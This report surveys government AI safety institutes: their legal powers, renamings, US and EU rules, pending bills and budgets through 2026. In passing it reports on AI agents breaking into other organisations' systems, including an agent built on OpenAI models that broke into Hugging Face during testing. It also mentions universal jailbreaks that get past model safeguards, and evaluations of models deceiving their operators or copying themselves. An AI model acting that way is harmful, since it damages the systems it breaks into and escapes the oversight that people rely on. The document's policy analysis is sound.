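# Government AI safety institutes: what they may do, what they cost, what they research, and whether they should work on compute verification

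## What is a government AI safety institute, and how did the idea spread?

A government AI safety institute is a public body whose technical staff test the most capable AI models, conduct or fund research on making them safe, and advise ministers on what they find. Britain opened the first one at a summit in November 2023, where the United States announced its own, and about a dozen governments have since set up something similar. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in 2025, and since the autumn of 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

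Most of these bodies are not regulators. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says the British institute would not determine regulation, declare any AI system "safe" or be responsible for a company's decision to release one. The main exception is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and impose sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

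The other institutes have expertise, and their governments listen to them. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

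Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in 2024 and looked for what they had in common. According to Iyer's summary of their findings in *From Safety to Innovation* (2024), all three were part of government, recruited technical experts and concentrated on the safety of advanced models. None tried to be the state's authority on everything to do with AI.

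### Models, compute and tests

The institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that governments had still not agreed on what counts as a frontier model.

A developer builds such a model by training it, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers. A program repeatedly changes those numbers to improve the network's predictions. Inference means running the finished model, with its numbers fixed, to answer a question or carry out a task.

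Training and inference both use compute, the processing power for AI, which people measure in chips, chip-hours or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of these chips, all working at full speed, would take just under twelve days.

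An official can apply a threshold like this before the model exists, because it depends only on the amount of arithmetic. But nobody can tell from that amount whether the finished model would help someone make a nerve agent, so someone has to test it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists the usual forms. Automated tests measure a model's abilities. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model produce harmful output. Uplift studies measure how much more a person can do with the model's help, and agent evaluations examine systems that act with some autonomy.

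Evaluators also test safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. A developer might train the model to refuse certain requests or run a filter that blocks certain answers. DSIT thought the safeguards of 2023 could not stop a determined attacker.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 ministers had no independent check on what AI companies told them. DSIT wrote that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most testing happened inside the big AI companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said developers should not be "marking their own homework". Developers also had no common standard of quality for their tests, so a reassuring result from one company might mean much less than the same result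 from another.

Independent auditors could have fixed part of this, but DSIT argued that testers should work inside the state because evaluations touching on national security need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments can use. For example, a tester judging whether a model's chemistry advice would help someone make a weapon may need information that no government will share with a company.

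DSIT also presented the institute as groundwork for regulation, arguing that governments could write effective rules only once they understood the technology better. It hoped the institute could pass safety information between rival firms, because competition law and trade secrets otherwise keep them from sharing it.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all welcomed the British institute at its launch. According to CSIS, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories of an October 2024 letter asking Congress to authorise the American institute in law. AI companies had made a partly commercial case for this in a letter that July. They argued that an authorised institute would help produce voluntary standards, which would make AI less risky for customers to adopt, and would help smaller firms that cannot do thorough testing themselves.

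This enthusiasm worried some observers. An institute that depends on companies for access to their models has good reason to stay friendly with them, and Iyer reported fears of "regulatory capture", in which a public body serves the industry it is supposed to watch. Kore and Dhawan recorded a related suspicion that governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter rules. Britain's experience has not dispelled that suspicion. DSIT promised a body that would inform regulation, but three years later calls for regulation are growing, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path.

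### From a British taskforce to a dozen institutes

The British institute grew out of a smaller taskforce that the government created in April 2023 and later named the Frontier AI Taskforce. By the autumn its chair, Ian Hogarth, had assembled the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a permanent institute on 26 October.

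The new institute took over only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed in the ministry, according to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023). On paper at least, this separated the people who tested models from the people whose job was to get more use out of them.

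The launch came on 2 November 2023, the second and last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety testing. DSIT gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Its early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- abilities that would help criminals or weapons-makers
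- effects on society, including bias and discrimination
- the strength of safeguards and other security measures
- abilities that might let a system slip out of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

The United States announced its institute at the same summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its first leader started in February 2024, the same month Japan founded its institute. When governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, South Korea announced plans for an institute, and the governments that had or planned institutes agreed to link them in the International Network.

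Founding dates depend a little on what counts as a founding, because some governments created a new body and others gave the role to an existing one. The dates below come mostly from CSIS and from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

| Government | Body | Date | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | The taskforce of April 2023 |
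| United States | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | New unit in NIST |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | New unit in the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Early 2024 | Existing centre, with a set-up grant from 2022 |
| European Union | EU AI Office | Early 2024; leadership in May | Existing Commission staff and mandates |
| France | AI evaluation programme | Announced May 2024 | Partnership of two public research bodies, Inria and LNE |
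| South Korea | AI safety institute | Announced May 2024 | Plan announced at the Seoul summit |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Announced 2024 | Five-year allocation in the federal budget |

Institutes built from scratch seem to have started work faster than those built on existing organisations. The Centre for Future Generations counted the days from each body's announcement to its senior appointments. The US had a head of AI safety after 74 days, and the UK had prominent researchers in place and a first progress report out after 81. The EU AI Office had gone 104 days without appointing a head for its safety unit. The think tank concluded that the AI Office was not really a safety institute and might do better to stick to enforcement. But time to a senior hire is a narrow measure, and Singapore does not fit the pattern. Its institute was also built on an existing organisation,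 yet it had already red-teamed a frontier model by the time of the count.

By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had some version of an institute, by Iyer's count, and India had announced a public consultation on another. Kore and Dhawan, writing after February 2025, added Germany, Brazil and Israel to the countries where institutes were emerging. Some of the later ones departed from the British model. Brazil, for example, wanted an institute focused on environmental uses of AI.

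### The renamings of 2025 and after

At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, safety was reduced to a side event. The American institute did not attend, and the US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The same month, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

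Kyle called this "the logical next step". The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, by which he meant the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kore and Dhawan found that staff edited the institute's public pages to match, changing "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removing passages about unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare.

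Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos objected that the government had dropped any attention to bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed. The founding paper supports their criticism, because in 2023 DSIT had planned evaluations of biased outputs and systemic discrimination and suggested research on finding bias in training data.

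Kore and Dhawan went further and wrote that the new remit left no room for the long-term impact of AI. That was wrong about loss of control, at least, because the letter to Burnham dealt with AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broad enough to include both fraud and loss of control.

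The US institute narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The name in that 29 May headline never came into use. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety".

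Lutnick gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He said that officials had for too long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Observers disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the core mission as continuing under a new name. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a sharp ideological break.

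The task list in Lutnick's statement gives some support to each reading. The department kept voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It added the tasks of assessing adversaries' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The list confines the centre's security evaluations to "demonstrable risks", and its examples do not include loss of control, which the Centre for Future Generations had listed in 2024 among the concerns of the American, British, Japanese and European bodies. The wording does not forbid work on loss of control, but the emphasis had shifted away from it.

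The American centre changed its name again in 2026, this time because of an order from President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that in September he ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The outlet warned of confusion, since researchers reserve that term for systems that outdo people at every mental task. The list of tasks on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

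UK AISI has also moved closer to the head of government, and the American centre may do the same. On 22 July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and transferred UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In October the Trump administration was planning to bring three of the American centre's senior officials into the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

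## What is each institute allowed and required to do?

UK AISI and US CAISI have both moved closer to the head of government, but neither has gained any legal power over AI companies. Both still test a model only when its developer agrees. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, restrict its sale in Europe and have its developer fined.

An institute's power depends on its legal basis, whom it answers to, what it can demand from a company, and what happens when it finds a problem. These matter most when a government and a developer disagree. When a developer cooperates willingly, a voluntary agreement can give testers most of what a law could, including access to models that nobody outside the company has seen.

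### The United Kingdom: access by consent

Ministers set up UK AISI without an Act of Parliament, as a directorate, which is an ordinary division of a ministry. They can also change it without a new law, and have already done so to rename it, narrow its remit and move it to the Cabinet Office.

The institute answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. No statute requires it to test every frontier model or publish its findings.

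It also can't require companies to do anything. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding, and a developer that stopped cooperating would not break any law. The institute's bargaining power comes from its expertise and from companies' wish to stay on good terms with the British government.

When UK AISI finds a problem, it tells the developer. Its tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses in the companies' protections against biological misuse, according to a commentary on the Australian site hey.paris. Some were new "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work on many requests. The companies then had to decide how to respond. The institute can also warn ministers, as it did in its letter to Burnham, but ministers have no special power to stop a model's release either.

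The Labour government once planned to change this. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation with some independence from ministers. By September 2026 the government had not brought such a bill to Parliament. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office instead brought it closer to the prime minister.

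A private member's bill that Lord Holmes reintroduced in March 2025 proposed a separate AI Authority but would have left UK AISI without powers of its own.

### The European Union: powers written into law

The EU AI Office has a much firmer legal basis. The European Commission created the office by a decision of January 2024. The AI Act, adopted later that year, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the office. The Commission could reorganise the office, but it would still be responsible for enforcing those rules until lawmakers changed the Act.

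The office's staff work for the Commission. Member states advise through a European AI Board. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert when the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU.

Companies have had duties under these rules since August 2025. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any large-scale risks they pose, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later.

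Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If these don't settle whether the developer is following the rules, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate EU-wide risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access to a model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

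Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first try to settle the matter by talking to the developer. If the developer of one of the most powerful models offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

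A developer that refuses any of this risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same limits apply to a developer that gives the Commission false information or denies it access to the model, so refusing to be tested is an offence in itself. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

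The Act does not require a developer to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. For models already on the market by August 2025, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave developers until August 2027 to comply.

The most important limit could be that the Act does not cover some models that a company keeps to itself. Its rules apply to models on the EU market, and its introductory text excludes those used purely for internal work that is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore run a very capable model inside its own laboratory, perhaps to help with its research, without having to tell the AI Office. US CAISI cannot compel developers to give it access, but some have let it test unreleased models.

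### The United States: agreements with a standards agency

The Commerce Department has made US CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. The executive branch created the centre, and FedScoop noted in 2026 that Congress had not formally authorised it. Its parent agency, NIST, is not a general regulator of technology companies.

US CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026).

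The agreements allow the centre to test models before and after release and to do research with the companies. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the model can do without them. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

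The developer mostly decides what happens after a worrying result. US CAISI can give the company feedback and share what it learned with the rest of the government. Its announcement described the aim as "voluntary product improvements". It can't delay a release or fine anyone.

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 kept government review of AI models before release voluntary. Tom's Hardware had mentioned reports in early May that the administration was considering making such review compulsory. The order told agencies to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received them. It also stated that the framework did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026).

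The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore can't check which agency is supposed to do the testing or what a company must do to count as taking part.

US CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked and which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

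Officially, the centre still belongs to the Commerce Department. But two former officials, who spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against current staff, told AP in November that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Their account fits the plan to move senior officials there, which Reuters reported in October, citing the news site The Information.

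Critics told AP that the new arrangement could politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because the centre has stopped publishing its research. By August members of Congress were asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped appearing, which the centre would have had to explain if it had a legal duty to publish.

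The hey.paris commentary urged Australia to base its institute in law, claiming that the American one "collapsed because it existed at executive discretion". "Collapsed" is too strong, since the centre signed three new agreements the following spring. The argument about executive discretion is better, because an administration was able to change the institute's name and priorities without asking Congress, and a statute could have fixed its main tasks. But a statute would not necessarily have protected Burns, since a president can often dismiss the head of an agency that Congress has authorised.

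### What the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force change

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Under the accord, each company should:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
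- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of it

Zvi Mowshowitz published the full text in his newsletter, thezvi. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign.

The accord is voluntary. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." At the same event, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

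The accord does not mention US CAISI and gives it no new powers. A company can fulfil the commitment to outside testing by hiring a private firm. AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies were keeping their promises. CAISI could in principle serve as an independent evaluator or check the work of private ones, but no signatory has to accept it in either role.

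If anything, the accord makes the centre's purpose less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked AP what role government testing plays if the biggest companies are also being encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire someone to do it. A company can restrict US CAISI's access or stop using it altogether, just as it can with a private evaluator, so more secure access does not set government testing apart.

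Mowshowitz was more optimistic and expected companies to keep the commitments because they are simple and obviously worthwhile. He gave most weight to the line that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. Rivals that agree on standards can get into trouble under competition law, and he thought written encouragement from the White House greatly reduced that risk, though he acknowledged that it was not a formal exemption. If he is right, the accord could lead to better safety standards, but the companies would write them, even though standards are supposed to be US CAISI's speciality.

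In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal AI policy and report to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* named its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

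Trump's announcement said the group's task was to keep America in the lead, and gave it no new authority to test models. The group is more likely to affect US CAISI politically. The centre used to be the government's main contact for AI companies that wanted their models tested, and now a more powerful group will also coordinate the government's dealings with those companies.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that putting Clayton and Michael in charge makes model safety look like a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He worried that risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights would get less attention. There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, especially those that would help somebody build a weapon, but they don't justify US CAISI stopping publication altogether.

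### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give US CAISI the legal basis it lacks. In February 2026 Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorise the centre to promote voluntary standards and create test facilities with the national laboratories (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026).

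The version of the AI Security and Innovation Act published by the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The committee approved the bill on 25 June, a week after its introduction (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more ambitious proposal. Their draft Great American AI Act would have written US CAISI into law and had it certify "independent verification organisations", private auditors of AI companies. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire one of these auditors to check their compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FedScoop described the standards that the centre itself would write as voluntary, so US CAISI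 would have had only indirect power over developers, through its decisions about which auditors to certify.

In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the government. Larger developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, including some that the EU's rules leave out. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

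The very largest developers would also need continuing assessments by licensed auditors. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Unlike the EU's powers, this one would let an official stop a company from developing a model before the model reached the market.

The bill's effect on US CAISI is less clear. In Trahan's summary, "the Under Secretary" licenses the auditors and receives the incident reports. If this means the under secretary of commerce who runs NIST, CAISI would probably do much of the technical work, since it has the testers. But the under secretary would hold the legal power and could give the work to someone else.

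Two other bills would give the strongest powers to agencies outside the Commerce Department. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make testing before release compulsory and put the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, in charge of it. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

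A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk reported that Gottheimer thought private testers lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. In 2023, DSIT made a similar argument for a state institute. But Gottheimer's argument doesn't explain why the NSA should do the testing instead of US CAISI, which already tests for these dangers and can work in classified settings.

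The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

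None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to be reintroduced.

The bill may have a better chance in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Trump could still veto it, and in June he chose a voluntary system rather than asking for a compulsory one.

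### The other institutes

Most other governments' institutes have even less formal power than Britain's. None of the eight bodies below can itself order a developer to hand over a model. Several are called institutes but consist of a small office that coordinates staff from other organisations.

| Country | Body | Where it sits | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | A coordinating office that works across several ministries. It produces guidance and testing methods. |
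| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute. The science ministry enforces the Act. |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University | A university research centre that the government chose as its national institute. |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | The ministry leads. A federal laboratory and a research charity supply much of the science. |
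| France | INESIA | Overseen by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | A network of existing public bodies, including Inria and LNE, with no legal identity of its own. |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | A network with a small hub. Universities and other partners do the research. |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | A government unit announced in November 2025 to monitor and test AI and share information about it. |
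| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | No single host | A network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that represents China abroad. Regulation belongs to other agencies. |

South Korea comes closest to the European approach, because its institute has a basis in law and a ministry can enforce the same law against companies. But the institute that tests models doesn't hold the enforcement powers. It can advise the ministry on a dangerous model, and the ministry has to decide whether its legal powers cover the problem.

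The Canadian AI Safety Institute spreads its work across several organisations. The innovation ministry leads it, the National Research Council supplies in-house researchers, and CIFAR, a research organisation, funds outside experts to study AI safety. The institute also carries out projects that the government requests, such as joint tests with other countries. It gives guidance to developers and the public, but its described role does not include supervising companies.

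A more basic difficulty for Australia, and for most countries on the list, is that the leading American developers build their models elsewhere and have less reason to give early access to a government whose market is small. The hey.paris commentary pointed out that an Australian test "before deployment" might happen only after the rest of the world had the model. It suggested that the institute specialise instead, for example in how models handle Australian accents, Indigenous names and local rules.

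The job advertisements went well beyond that, asking for people to work on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, all of which are easier to study with early access to the models. The EU also depends on models from American companies, but it can get access in a way Australia can't, because its market is too large for most developers to give up and the AI Act makes cooperation with testers a condition of selling there.

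## How much money and how many staff does each institute have?

Australia's institute has little money, and Australia is a small market. The government committed A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. UK AISI has £60 million for the financial year that began in April 2026, and in October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). US CAISI, which has agreements with five leading developers, gets about $10 million a year.

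The British yearly figures come from the research budgets of DSIT, which ran the institute until July 2026. The American figure comes from the spending deal for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), as reported in MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

Staff numbers are rougher. In May 2026, a New York Times article in The Indian Express put UK AISI's staff at roughly 100. Two months later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as US CAISI. Together, these figures suggest that US CAISI employs about 30 people.

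| Institute | Headline sum | Period | Yearly average | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | £66 million | About 100 (May 2026) | DSIT; The Indian Express |
| UK AISI | £240 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60 million | As above | DSIT |
| UK AISI | Additional £120 million | Not stated | Depends on the period | As above | HM Treasury |
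| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | October 2025 to September 2026 | $10 million | About 30, by inference | MeriTalk; Transformer |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | C$10 million | Partner bodies supply many of the researchers | 2024 federal budget |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Four years | A$7.5 million | Began recruiting before its planned start in early 2026 | hey.paris |
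| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Set-up grant from 2022 | Not comparable | University researchers | Singapore government |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | – | – | More than 140 planned in 2024 | European Commission |

Australian and Canadian dollars are worth less than American ones, so both countries' institutes get less than US CAISI. Singapore's grant pays for research on digital trust in general, and came before the government chose the centre as its national institute. The EU AI Office's 140 staff include lawyers and people who promote the use of AI in European industry, so the number who could test a model is much lower.

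The institutes in Japan, South Korea, India and France don't fit well into the table, because they either borrow staff or belong to a larger organisation. India's comes under the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly 104 billion rupees) over five years. Most of that pays for other things, such as computing power for Indian companies and researchers.

### Why the British totals disagree

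Sources give at least five different figures for UK AISI's funding. The oldest is the £100 million that the government promised in 2023, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* lists as the institute's initial funding.

The £66 million was for the 2025/26 financial year, and the £240 million covers the following four years at £60 million a year. The government announced the £240 million in June 2025 as part of £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

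The £240 million was planned for later years, and the year with a budget of about £66 million had ended by September 2026. An opinion piece in Mint that month misread both figures, saying that the institute "got" £240 million in 2025 and giving the £66 million as its annual budget. Before the October announcement, the government had planned to cut the institute's yearly budget by 9%, even before inflation.

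The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had £360 million in government backing, but did not break the figure down. Allocations from April 2025 to March 2030 then came to £306 million, and adding the whole £100 million from 2023 would bring the total to £406 million, more than the newspaper reported. The institute may have spent about £54 million before April 2025, which would account for the difference, but this is a guess. Healey announced £120 million five months after the article appeared, so it is probably a coincidence that this and £240 million also add up to £360 million.

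The £120 million is in addition to the £240 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade association, calls it "another £120m" and says that techUK had asked for an increase. The Treasury's announcement did not say what period UK AISI's money covers, although it promised the AI Economics Institute, a separate body, £23 million "over the next three years".

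If ministers spread the £120 million over the four years to March 2030, UK AISI will have an average of £90 million a year. If they start in April 2027 and spread it over three years, it will have £100 million in each of those years. If they spent it faster, the institute would grow quickly and then have to shrink or ask for more money.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments and companies had shut down websites on 22 October, before the announcement, because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. UK AISI received less than a third of the £415 million that techUK counted for AI security. Another £165 million went to work on biological threats, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab.

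The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). UK AISI will probably benefit from working with these new bodies, but it will also have to compete with them for the few people who understand both AI and biology, or AI and hacking.

### The American budget

Congress funds US CAISI one year at a time. For fiscal 2026, it provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for US CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. In an April 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), members of the House asked the committees that control spending to fully fund NIST's AI work.

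The centre's budget hasn't kept up with its work. It also got $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST officials put the current figure slightly higher, at $11.0 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the Trump administration wanted to raise the centre's budget to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The administration also wanted to cut NIST's laboratory budget from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

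The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended less, up to $15 million, and told NIST to use part of it for grants on AI chip security and ways to verify where chips are. Even if the centre received the full amount, it would therefore have less than $5 million extra for testing models.

US CAISI's budget is probably still close to last year's. Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills when the new financial year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and such laws usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level.

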